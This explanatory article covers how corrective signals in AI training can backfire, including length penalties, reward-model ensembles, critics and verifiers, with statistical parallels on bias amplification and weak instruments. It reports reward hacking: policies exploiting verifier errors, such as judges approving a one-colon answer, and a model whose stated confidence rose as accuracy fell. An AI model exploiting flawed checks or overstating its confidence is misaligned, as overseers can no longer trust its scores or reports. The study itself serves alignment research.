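# Can a corrective signal in AI oversight make things worse than no correction?

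## What a corrective signal is, and what it is compared with

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on long answers, and its average answer shrank from 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170. But the model correctly answered only 41% of a set of trivia questions, compared with 56% after the same training without the penalty.

The penalty is a corrective signal, meaning a score, penalty, critique or check that developers add to reduce a known error in how they train or judge an AI system. Here the error was a bias towards length, since reward scores learned from human judgements are often higher for long answers, whatever their quality. Other corrective signals include second reward models, critics that comment on a draft, and programs that check answers. Each has its own errors, and some have left a system worse than it would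 have been without them.

### From human comparisons to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is rarely one correct answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The next stage therefore uses preference data, which annotators produce by reading a prompt with two answers and marking the better one.

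Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The recorded preference does not show which of those qualities led to the choice.

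A reward model turns many such marks into a score. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number $\hat r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))}}$$

Annotators are expected to choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% of the time when it leads by two. These percentages depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change them.

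The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward $r^*$ that the designers care about but can seldom measure directly. If the better answers in the preference data also tend to be longer, the proxy can reward length as well as quality.

### Optimising against the proxy

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the policy far from the fine-tuned model it started as, to answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the full objective is

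$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It equals zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

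$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$ and 98% at $\beta=0.25$. A smaller $\beta$ means more optimisation. The KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model but, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, it does not correct the faults. The penalty is part of the ordinary pipeline, whether or not a further correction is added.

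Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without any training. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence of the selected answers from the starting model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 0.64 for $n=4$ and 1.84 for $n=16$. It also shows that the selected answer outscores a single fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $n=16$.

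The KL formula gives an upper bound, although earlier work treated it as exact. The actual divergence can be much smaller. If the original model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence from it never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$, however large $n$ becomes. The bound depends only on $n$, so it is the same for any two reward functions compared at the same $n$.

### Verifiers and their errors

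For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward with a verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers by method. Some compare the final answer with a reference, some run the program against tests, and some are language models that judge the answer.

A verifier can fail in two directions. A false positive is an incorrect answer that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, treat the verdict as a noisy reading of the true reward. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is then the chance that an incorrect answer passes, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct one fails. One number combines the two:

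$$J = (1-\rho^-)-\rho^+$$

$J$, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) interpret it as the verifier's net ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of incorrect answers than of correct ones. The measured rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

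| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model serving as verifier | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Inverted (hypothetical) | 60% | 60% | −0.20 |

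The AceMath figures come from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so they are only loosely comparable with the others. Even so, the table shows that $J$ doesn't distinguish between types of error. The AceMath model and the language-model verifier have similar $J$ values, but one errs mostly by rejecting correct answers and the other mostly by accepting wrong ones.

$J$ also determines how much a real improvement raises the average score. If a policy answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, its average score is $\rho^+ + Jp$. When $J$ is 0.5, a ten-point gain in accuracy raises the average score by only five points.

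Both error rates depend on the verifier and the set of answers it checks. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that commonly used rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, and 22% on a harder problem set. Optimisation also changes the set of answers, and some errors are exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A static test set with no such responses would not reveal this error.

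### Where each correction enters

A reward penalty changes the score itself. In the opening case, the trainers replaced $\hat r(x,y)$ with $\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,n_{\text{tok}}/100$ and left all later steps unchanged. Here $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

An extra reward model enters at the same place, but as a second measure of general quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Preference data determine only the differences between scores, so two reward models can score answers to the same prompt at different overall levels, which makes a median or a minimum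 meaningless. The team therefore added a training term that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

A critic comes in after the model has written an answer. It produces comments in ordinary language, and the model revises its answer or a judge reads the comments before deciding. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a separate critic model that learns both to tell right answers from wrong ones and to give feedback that helps. (In reinforcement learning the word "critic" also names a component that predicts future reward, which is a different thing.)

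A verifier can provide the reward during training or filter finished answers. It is a corrective signal when developers add it to a system that already has a way of scoring answers. Huang and colleagues did this by having a language model recheck every answer that a rule-based checker had rejected, to recover false negatives. The policy they trained on the combined verdicts averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with the rule-based checker alone.

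The same design can lower $J$ if the second checker is different. Suppose the table's language-model verifier rechecks every answer that the table's rule-based checker rejects. The rule-based checker rejects every incorrect answer, so all of them reach the verifier, which accepts 33.6%. Even if the verifier also accepts every correct answer it receives, $J$ falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Huang and colleagues avoided this because more than 98% of the answers their combination accepted were correct. A lower $J$ is a warning of harm but doesn't prove it, because harm depends on what the optimised policy ends up doing.

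### Worse than no correction

The no-correction baseline is the same system, with the same data and the same amount of optimisation, minus the added signal. Write $\pi_0$ for the policy that results without the correction and $\pi_c$ for the policy that results with it. The correction makes things worse when

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_c}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]$$

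In a small example, a model starts out giving two answers equally often, a correct one of 200 tokens and a wrong one of 100 tokens. The reward model scores the correct answer one point higher. With $\beta=1$ and no length penalty, training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 73%. A penalty of half a point per hundred tokens halves the correct answer's lead, and the share reaches only 62%. At two points per hundred tokens, the wrong answer scores higher and the share drops to 27%, so both penalties are worse than no correction.

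The choice of baseline matters because the milder penalty still leaves the model better than it started. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, usually the starting model. Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but optimising the proxy pushes true reward below the base policy's level. By that standard, a result of 62% is not hacking. Conversely, if training without a correction lowers a model from 50% to 40%, and training with one lowers it only to 45%, the corrected model counts as hacked even though the correction helped. In the trivia experiment, the two baselines coincide because the untrained model and the model trained without a penalty both scored 56%.

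A correction that helps less than expected is not harmful. If developers hoped to raise true reward by five points and raised it by one, the signal may not have been worth the effort, but it still improved the result.

Comparing signals at equal optimisation requires a measure of optimisation. For best-of-n, this can be $n$. For reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed. But halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, so a correction that narrows the spread of scores also weakens the optimisation, which alone may explain some of the difference in true reward. Reporting the KL divergence each policy reached makes this effect visible.

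In ordinary over-optimisation, the proxy stays fixed, with no correction, while a model is increasingly optimised against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model's reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, then stalled or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the part played by data. In their model, $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ support a gain of at most about

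$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on. Doubling the preference data raises that limit by only 0.69. To test a correction, developers hold $K$ still and change the reward. The two effects can interact, since a correction may shift the point where true reward peaks. It could then cost a little under light optimisation and save a great deal under heavy optimisation, so a comparison at one budget settles the question only for that budget.

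### Four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues sort the outcomes of corrections into four types, based on what happened to true reward and whether some other bias changed.

| Outcome | True reward, against the baseline | Other biases |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Higher | Ideally unchanged |
| No effect | The same | Unchanged |
| Overcorrection | Lower | Unchanged |
| Bias substitution | The same or lower | At least one has shifted |

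A correction can succeed in raising true reward even though a second bias has also grown. It typically has no effect when the policy was hardly using the targeted feature. Overcorrection happens either because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or because it removes something that mattered, such as the useful detail in a long answer, in which case no strength will work. The trivia experiment counts as bias substitution because the model's stated confidence went up as its accuracy went down.

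A correction's row in this table depends on the answers the model produces after optimisation against the corrected reward, called the policy-induced distribution. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers instead, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can distinguish success from overcorrection or bias substitution.

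## When an imperfect correction raises the error

A correction can raise the error on a fixed set of answers, before any policy trains against it. Suppose annotators reward citations for their own sake, so that an answer with citations scores $b$ points too high compared with an equally good answer without them. A developer subtracts $c$ points from every answer with citations. The remaining error is $b-c$, and the correction has made things worse if

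$$|b-c|>|b|$$

A correction $c$ raises the error if it has the wrong sign, and so adds to the bias $b$, or if it has the right sign but is more than twice as large as $b$. If the bias is 1 point, a penalty of 1.5 overshoots but still halves the error. A penalty of 2.5 leaves an error of −1.5, which is larger in magnitude than the original bias.

### Noise, and the best partial weight

A fixed penalty is the simplest case. If a language model estimates the citation bias separately for each answer, the correction varies from answer to answer. Let it have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The mean squared error after subtracting it is $(b-m)^2+v$, so the error grows when

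$$(b-m)^2+v>b^2$$

With no noise, this condition reduces to the two cases above. If the correction is right on average, so that $m=b$, it raises the error once its standard deviation exceeds the bias. For example, with $b=1$, $m=1$ and $v=2$, the correction removes the whole bias but doubles the squared error from 1 to 2.

The developer can instead subtract only a fraction $w$ of the correction. The squared error becomes $(b-wm)^2+w^2v$, which is smallest at

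$$w^*=\frac{bm}{m^2+v}$$

In the example, the best weight is one third, which gives a squared error of 0.67, of which 0.44 comes from the remaining bias and 0.22 from noise. The error returns to its uncorrected level at twice the best weight, here two thirds, and any larger weight is worse than no correction.

If the correction points the right way on average, giving it a small enough weight reduces the error, however noisy it is. If it points the wrong way on average, $w^*$ is negative and no positive weight helps. Developers rarely know $b$, $m$ and $v$, so they have to estimate them from answers whose true quality they can measure.

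The bias may also differ between answers. If $e$ is the error in an answer's score and $c$ is the correction subtracted from that score, the best weight on the correction is $\mathbb{E}[ec]/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, which depends on whether the correction is large where the error is large. Suppose half the answers score 2 points too high and the other half are accurate. A correction that takes 2 points off the accurate half and leaves the rest alone has the right average size, 1 point, but it doubles the mean squared error from 2 to 4. The best weight for this correction is zero because it changes only the scores that were already accurate.

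A smaller error in the scores doesn't guarantee better choices. Suppose the answer with citations is better by half a point, and the bias adds a point to its lead. A correction of 1.8 points reduces the size of the error from 1 to 0.8, but the worse answer now scores higher. At $\beta=1$, for a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, the share of better answers falls from 82% to 43%. On a prompt where the answer with citations is worse by half a point, the same correction raises that share from 38% to 79%. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average share rises slightly, from 59.8% to 60.6%. It falls below the uncorrected level once the correction exceeds 2 points, again twice the bias. This limit is lower if citations more often accompany the better answer.

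### Errors that cancel

Systems often have more than one bias, and a correction usually targets only one. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 3 points too many for its confident tone and 2 points too few for its plain formatting, so the answer scores 1 point too high overall. Correcting only the formatting bias leaves the score 3 points too high, and correcting only the tone bias leaves it 2 points too low. Either correction increases the total error, even though it completely removes the bias it targets. The first raises a score that was already too high, and the second lowers it by more than twice the original error. Removing one of two opposing biases increases the error whenever the remaining bias is more than half the size of the one removed.

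Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, compared villages in India where the council presidency was reserved for members of disadvantaged groups with villages where it was not. They used spending from the year before the reservations took effect, so the true effect was zero and any other estimate was bias. For spending on water infrastructure, the unadjusted comparison gave 0.3 thousand rupees, which was almost exactly right. Adjusting for district, a standard precaution, moved the estimate to −10.2. Differences between districts had contributed a bias of +9.3, which offset a bias of −9.0 from other sources.

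When the model also included population, literacy and other village characteristics, the district adjustment moved six of the seven spending and construction estimates further from zero. Only the shift for water was clearly larger than its standard error, so water is a strong case of unmasking and the others are doubtful.

### Bias amplification

A correction can also increase the existing bias rather than reduce it. This can happen when a developer estimates how large a penalty should be. Suppose the developer has a log of answers and ratings and wants to know how much citations alone raise a rating. Accurate answers tend to contain more citations and earn higher ratings, but the log doesn't record accuracy. Accuracy is then a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause (citations) and the outcome (the rating). The crude estimate attributes some of accuracy's effect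 to citations.

The log records whether the model was instructed to cite sources. The developer assigned this instruction at random, and it affects ratings only by changing the number of citations, so it is an instrument. Adjusting for it by comparing only answers written under the same instruction makes the estimate worse, even though adjustment seems natural because the instruction predicts both citations and ratings.

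*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) gives a short derivation for linear relationships. With every variable scaled to variance 1, let $b$ be the true effect of citations on the rating, $a$ the effect of the instruction on citations, $p$ the effect of accuracy on citations, and $q$ the effect of accuracy on the rating.

- Without adjustment, an answer with one more unit of citations has on average $p$ more units of accuracy, so the estimate is $b+pq$ and its bias is $pq$.
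- Among answers with the same instruction, the variance of citations drops from 1 to $1-a^2$. The covariance between citations and accuracy is still $p$, because the instruction was random.
- One more unit of citations now goes with $p/(1-a^2)$ more units of accuracy, so the bias becomes

$$\frac{pq}{1-a^2}$$

At $a=0.8$, adjustment multiplies the bias in the estimate by 2.78, from 0.25 to 0.69. If the true effect is 0.3, the crude estimate is 0.55 and the adjusted estimate is 0.99. A developer who subtracts the crude estimate as a penalty leaves an error of −0.25, slightly smaller in magnitude than the original 0.3. Subtracting the adjusted estimate leaves an error of −0.69, which is larger in magnitude than the original because the penalty is more than twice the true effect.

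Bhattacharya and Vogt (2007), in *Do Instrumental Variables Belong in Propensity Scores?*, explain the effect by splitting the variation in the cause into a bad part, which is related to hidden influences on the outcome, and a good part, which isn't. Adjusting for an instrument removes good variation, so a larger share of what remains is bad.

Bhattacharya and Vogt's main example is a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned kindergarten pupils to small or regular classes. Some pupils had changed class type by third grade, so they used the original assignment as an instrument for the class pupils were actually in. They estimated that small classes raised third-grade reading scores by 8.73 points. A regression that ignored the original assignment gave 6.00, and one that adjusted for it gave 2.97. If 8.73 is right, the adjustment roughly doubled the error, but that estimate has a standard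 error of 2 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Middleton and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by again choosing an outcome that the treatment was known not to affect. They used data on 463,489 people from a 2006 experiment with recorded phone calls urging people to vote, and estimated the "effect" of receiving a call on turnout in 2004.

| Adjusted for | Estimated effect on 2004 turnout (true effect: 0) |
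|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8 points |
| Random assignment to be called | 47.8 points |
| Voting precinct | 27.2 points |
| Turnout in other earlier elections | 1.7 points |
| Other earlier turnout and random assignment | 7.7 points |

Earlier turnout was a good correction because it captured much of the hidden difference between people who received the call and people who did not. Adjusting for precinct removed almost no bias and amplified the rest, even though precinct is not strictly an instrument. This happened because precincts differed in how many people the calls reached and in how many people voted, but the two differences were almost unrelated.

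### When adjustment still pays

Most variables affect the outcome at least a little, so adjusting for them removes some bias but amplifies the rest. Suppose the instruction to cite also makes answers better organised, which directly raises ratings by 0.3. If we don't adjust for the instruction, this effect adds a bias of $0.8\times0.3=0.24$ to the hidden 0.25, for a total of 0.49. Adjusting removes the 0.24 but amplifies the 0.25 to 0.69, so the estimate still gets worse. By Pearl's formula, adjusting reduces the total bias only if the direct effect exceeds 0.56.

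In *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, Steiner and Kim (2016) express the same condition as a ratio. When the two biases have the same sign and the variables that cause them are uncorrelated, adjusting raises the error if the hidden bias divided by the removed bias exceeds $(1-a^2)/a^2$.

| Variable's effect on the cause, $a$ | Multiplier on the hidden bias | Adjusting does harm if hidden bias ÷ removed bias exceeds |
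|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.23 |

Amplification is therefore a serious danger mainly with variables that nearly determine the cause. In a second example from Bhattacharya and Vogt, on a heart catheter used in intensive care, the instrument was admission on a weekday. Its correlation with treatment was only 0.057, and adjusting for it changed the estimated effect on 60-day mortality from 7.6 to 7.4 percentage points. (Using so weak a variable as an instrument carries a different risk, because the estimate then divides by a number close to zero.)

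Many statisticians had advised researchers to adjust for every available variable that precedes the treatment, especially those that predict it well. That advice is sound if the variables together account for all confounding, since no hidden bias is then left to amplify and the only drawback is a less precise estimate. Where some confounding remains, Pearl recommends choosing variables by their effect on the outcome instead. This protects against amplification but not against unmasking. In the Indian data, removing a real and large bias raised the error. Choosing well requires some knowledge of the hidden bias, which the data alone don't provide.

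The multiplier is exact only for linear relationships. Pearl shows that in non-linear relationships, adjusting for an instrument can reduce existing bias or introduce bias where there was none.

### Adjusting for a noisy measure of the confounder

A more hopeful result concerns a correction aimed at the confounder itself. Suppose the developer runs a verifier over the logged answers and adjusts for its verdicts, as an imperfect record of accuracy. Epidemiologists had long assumed that such an adjustment removes part of the bias, so that the result lies between the crude estimate and the true one. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved it for a cause and a confounder that each take two values, under three conditions:

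- The confounder is the only one. Here, nothing except accuracy affects both citations and ratings.
- The errors in measuring it are unrelated to the cause and the outcome. A verifier that goes easier on answers with citations breaks this condition.
- The confounder pushes the outcome in the same direction whether or not the cause is present. Accuracy must not raise ratings for answers with citations and lower them for answers without.

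The third condition is unnecessary if the question is only how citations affected the answers that had them. It matters for the average effect over all answers, and Ogburn and VanderWeele construct an example where the condition fails and adjustment makes the estimate worse. The true risk ratio, meaning the outcome's probability with the cause divided by its probability without it, is 1.246. The crude estimate is 1.244, so adjustment could improve it very little. Adjusting for a measure that mislabels a quarter of the cases without the confounder gives 1.203.

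When a confounder has more than two levels, adjusting for a noisy measure of it can leave more bias than no adjustment, or reverse the direction of the bias, according to an earlier result by Brenner that Ogburn and VanderWeele recount. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, identify a broad class of cases in which adjustment still helps. In these cases, the confounder pushes the treatment and the outcome each in a consistent direction, and higher values of the noisy measure indicate higher values of the confounder. The formal version of this second condition covers added Gaussian noise and the sorting of ages or incomes into bands. Zhang and Lee also checked earlier counterexamples in which researchers had split a continuous confounder into two groups, and in every one the confounder's effect on the treatment or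 the outcome changed direction.

The guarantee breaks down when a second confounder stays hidden. Steiner and Kim derive the bias that remains in the linear case. Let $B_X$ be the bias from the measured confounder, $B_U$ the bias from an uncorrelated hidden one, and $\gamma$ the reliability of the measure, which is the share of its variance that comes from the real variable. After adjustment the bias is

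$$\frac{B_U+(1-\gamma)B_X}{1-a^2\gamma}$$

where $a$ is now the measured confounder's effect on the cause. With no hidden confounder, $B_U=0$ and the result always lies between zero and the crude bias. For instance, with $B_X=0.25$, $a=0.5$ and a reliability of one half, the bias falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

Adding a hidden confounder can reverse this. With $B_X=0.24$, $B_U=0.25$ and $a=0.8$, the crude bias is 0.49. Adjusting for a perfect measure raises it to 0.69, and adjusting for one with a reliability of one half raises it to 0.54. When the two biases point the same way, noise in the measure weakens the effect of adjustment but never changes whether adjustment helps or harms.

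When the biases oppose each other, a noisy measure can do better than a perfect one. Suppose the biases are +3 and −2, as before, and the developer can measure only the source of the first. If amplification is negligible, a perfect measure removes all of the +3 and leaves −2, whereas a measure with a reliability of one third removes 1 point and leaves no net bias. The noise reduces the correction to a third of its full size, which happens to be the right amount here, so a more reliable measure would make the estimate worse.

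Steiner and Kim show that adjusting for a measured variable can raise the error even when it is almost perfectly correlated with the hidden confounder, if the variable affects the cause strongly enough. In the simulations of *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* (2017), which adjusted for several noisy measures at once, correlation between the true variables lowered the bias, but correlation between their measurement errors added to it. Two verifiers built on the same language model are likely to have correlated errors.

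## Weak instruments: dividing by a signal that is nearly zero

Adjusting for an instrument amplifies hidden bias, but an analyst can instead use the instrument to remove confounding that nobody has measured. This method, instrumental-variables estimation, keeps only the variation in the cause that comes from the instrument and measures how the outcome moves with it. The estimate is one covariance divided by another, so when the divisor is close to zero, a small error in the numerator becomes a large error in the estimate.

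### Birthdays, schooling and earnings

Economists have long tried to measure how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. A plain regression (ordinary least squares) compares people who had more schooling with people who had less. But more able people may stay in school longer and also earn more, in which case the estimated effect of schooling includes part of the effect of ability. Census data don't record ability, so researchers using them can't adjust for it.

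In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used the quarter of the year a man was born in as an instrument for his schooling. American law typically required children to start first grade in the autumn of the year they turned six and to stay in school until they turned 16. A boy born in January started when he was almost seven and could leave in the middle of tenth grade, while one born in December started before he was six and could not leave until after tenth grade. Birthdays therefore changed some men's schooling for reasons that seem to have little to do with ability.

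Bound, Jaeger and Baker re-examined the result in *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation* (1995). Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter of the year had about 0.1 years less schooling than the others and earned 1.1% less. If birthdays affect earnings only through schooling, the 0.1-year difference explains the whole 1.1% gap, so a full year of schooling raises earnings by about 11%.

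The general formula follows in two steps. Let $X$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome, $\beta$ the true effect and $u$ everything else that influences the outcome, so that $Y=\beta X+u$. Taking the covariance of both sides with the instrument $Z$ gives $\text{cov}(Z,Y)=\beta\,\text{cov}(Z,X)+\text{cov}(Z,u)$. Dividing by $\text{cov}(Z,X)$ gives

$$\frac{\text{cov}(Z,Y)}{\text{cov}(Z,X)}=\beta+\frac{\text{cov}(Z,u)}{\text{cov}(Z,X)}$$

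The left-hand side is the instrumental-variables estimate. A valid instrument is unrelated to $u$, so in a large sample the last term vanishes and the estimate equals $\beta$. In the earlier citation example, the random instruction to cite sources has a covariance of 0.24 with ratings and 0.8 with citations. Their ratio is 0.3, the true effect, whereas the crude estimate was 0.55.

### A slightly invalid instrument

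Few instruments outside a randomised experiment are perfectly valid. Suppose the cause $X$ and the hidden influences $u$ each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The plain regression then overstates the effect by 0.3. An analyst finds an instrument whose correlation is only 0.03 with the hidden influences, but only 0.05 with the cause. The corrected estimate overstates the effect by $0.03/0.05=0.6$. If the true effect is 0.5, the plain regression gives 0.8 and the correction gives 1.1.

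The instrument is ten times cleaner than the cause, yet the corrected estimate is twice as wrong. Bound and colleagues give the general ratio for a single instrument:

$$\frac{\text{error with the instrument}}{\text{error of the plain regression}}=\frac{\text{corr}(Z,u)}{\text{corr}(X,u)}\times\frac{1}{\text{corr}(Z,X)}$$

If the instrument's correlation with the cause were 0.1, the two methods would have the same error. At 0.5, the correction would remove four-fifths of the error. More data would shrink the standard error, but the weak instrument's estimate would still be wrong even in an infinitely large sample.

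Quarter of birth explains between 0.01% and 0.02% of the variation in schooling, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.010 to 0.014. By the formula, the correction loses its advantage once the instrument is about 1% as contaminated as schooling itself. Bound and colleagues found several possible sources of contamination, including seasonal differences in schizophrenia and school attendance. Their most telling calculation starts from the 1980 census, in which young children born in the first quarter lived in families with about 2.4% less income per head. Other studies had put the correlation between parents' and children's long-run incomes at 0.4 or more. Together these figures imply that men born in the first quarter would earn 0.95% less than other men, even if their birthdays had no effect on their schooling.

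That is nearly all of the 1.1% difference in earnings. The calculation is rough, since the census children were born four decades after the men in the study. Bound and colleagues thought the income gap was probably larger in the 1930s, because births were more seasonal then, but they had no direct measurement of it. Still, after division by 0.1, a family-income difference of 2.4%, which would hardly matter in most studies, could account for most of an estimated 11% return to schooling.

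### A valid instrument that is too weak

A valid instrument can also fail if it is weak. The analyst has to use the same data to estimate how strongly the instrument affects the cause, and even a useless instrument appears to explain a little of the cause's variation by chance. That variation is as confounded as the rest, so with a useless instrument the corrected estimate is, on average, the same as the plain regression estimate.

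Analysts measure the strength of instruments with the $F$ statistic. It compares the variation in the cause that the instruments explain with the variation that the same number of irrelevant variables would explain by chance, so useless instruments give an $F$ of about 1. In a large sample, $F$ is roughly the sample size times the share of the variation explained, divided by the number of instruments. With 329,509 men, an explained share of 0.012% and three instruments, $F$ is about 13.

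Let $F_0$ be the instruments' underlying strength, meaning the value without the contribution of chance. With several valid instruments, the share of the plain regression's bias that survives the correction is roughly

$$\frac{1}{F_0+1}$$

All the bias remains when $F_0$ is 0, half when it is 1 and a tenth when it is 9. The measured $F$ is on average about one point higher than $F_0$, so $1/F$ gives a quick estimate of the share that remains. Exact calculations by Bound and colleagues for ten instruments give similar shares of 47% at a strength of 1, 17% at 4 and 8% at 10.

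Weak but valid instruments therefore pull the estimate back towards the plain regression estimate but, on average, no further from the truth than that. The harm comes from variance, and from standard errors that hide the problem. *The Cure Can Be Worse than the Disease* (Bound, Jaeger and Baker, 1993), an earlier version of the paper, reports a specification that used quarter of birth alone and had an $F$ of 0.09. The estimated effect of a year of schooling on the logarithm of earnings was 0.677, which means that each extra year would nearly double a man's pay. The standard error was 1.536, so no reader would have taken the estimate seriously.

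With many weak instruments, the warning disappears. Angrist and Krueger combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to create as many as 180 instruments, which gave more precise estimates. At Krueger's suggestion, Bound and colleagues reran some of these regressions 500 times with randomly generated quarters of birth. The table shows the estimated return to a year of schooling, in hundredths of a log point (roughly per cent). The plain regression gives 6.3 throughout.

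| Instruments | F | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of birth (3 instruments) | 13.5 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| Quarter by year of birth (28) | 1.6 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| The same, plus quarter by state of birth (178) | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Random quarters, 28 instruments | about 1 | 6.1 on average | 3.9 |
| Random quarters, 178 instruments | about 1 | 6.0 on average | 1.5 |

The random instruments contain no information about schooling. Yet with 178 of them, a typical run gives an estimated return of 6%, which is close to the plain regression's estimate and four standard errors from zero. Only the $F$ statistic shows that the instruments are uninformative, so an economist who saw just the estimate and its standard error might conclude that the plain regression was right.

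This test shows that a small standard error and agreement with the uncorrected estimate are no evidence that a correction worked. The real birthdays may still have been of some use, since their $F$ of 1.9 suggests that around half of the plain regression's bias remained, and the real estimate was somewhat higher than the random ones.

### How strong an instrument needs to be

After this work, economists adopted the rule that an instrument is strong enough if $F$ exceeds 10. In *Consistency without Inference*, Young (2022) examined how such checks perform in practice, using 1,309 instrumental-variables regressions from 30 papers in American Economic Association journals. Young simulated new data from each regression with the instrument valid by construction, so any failure came from weakness and noise.

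When the simulated errors were uneven and clustered, as real ones are, the correction had a larger average squared error than the plain regression in 26 of the 30 papers. With errors built from each paper's own residuals, it did worse in 19. Both counts exclude estimates more than ten times the size of the true effect. The correction performed poorly partly because a few observations often account for much of the variation in the instrument. In the average paper, a single observation or cluster (such as one state or village) supplied 18% of that variation.

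Tests based on $F$ gave little protection. In Young's simulations with realistic errors, 38% of the regressions that passed a standard test of instrument strength had a nominal 5% test that rejected the true effect more than 10% of the time. Among the regressions that failed the strength test, the share was 35%.

Tests based on the plain regression were also unreliable. In those simulations, nominal 5% tests rejected the true effect 75% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the correction. The plain estimates had a lower average squared error, but their stated uncertainty was far too small. The corrected estimates were so imprecise that, in the published papers, their confidence intervals almost always included the plain estimate.

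Keane and Neal (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, argue that the threshold of 10 is too low even with well-behaved errors and a single valid instrument. For returns to schooling, they conclude that an analyst needs an $F$ of at least 50 to be confident that the correction will outperform the plain regression.

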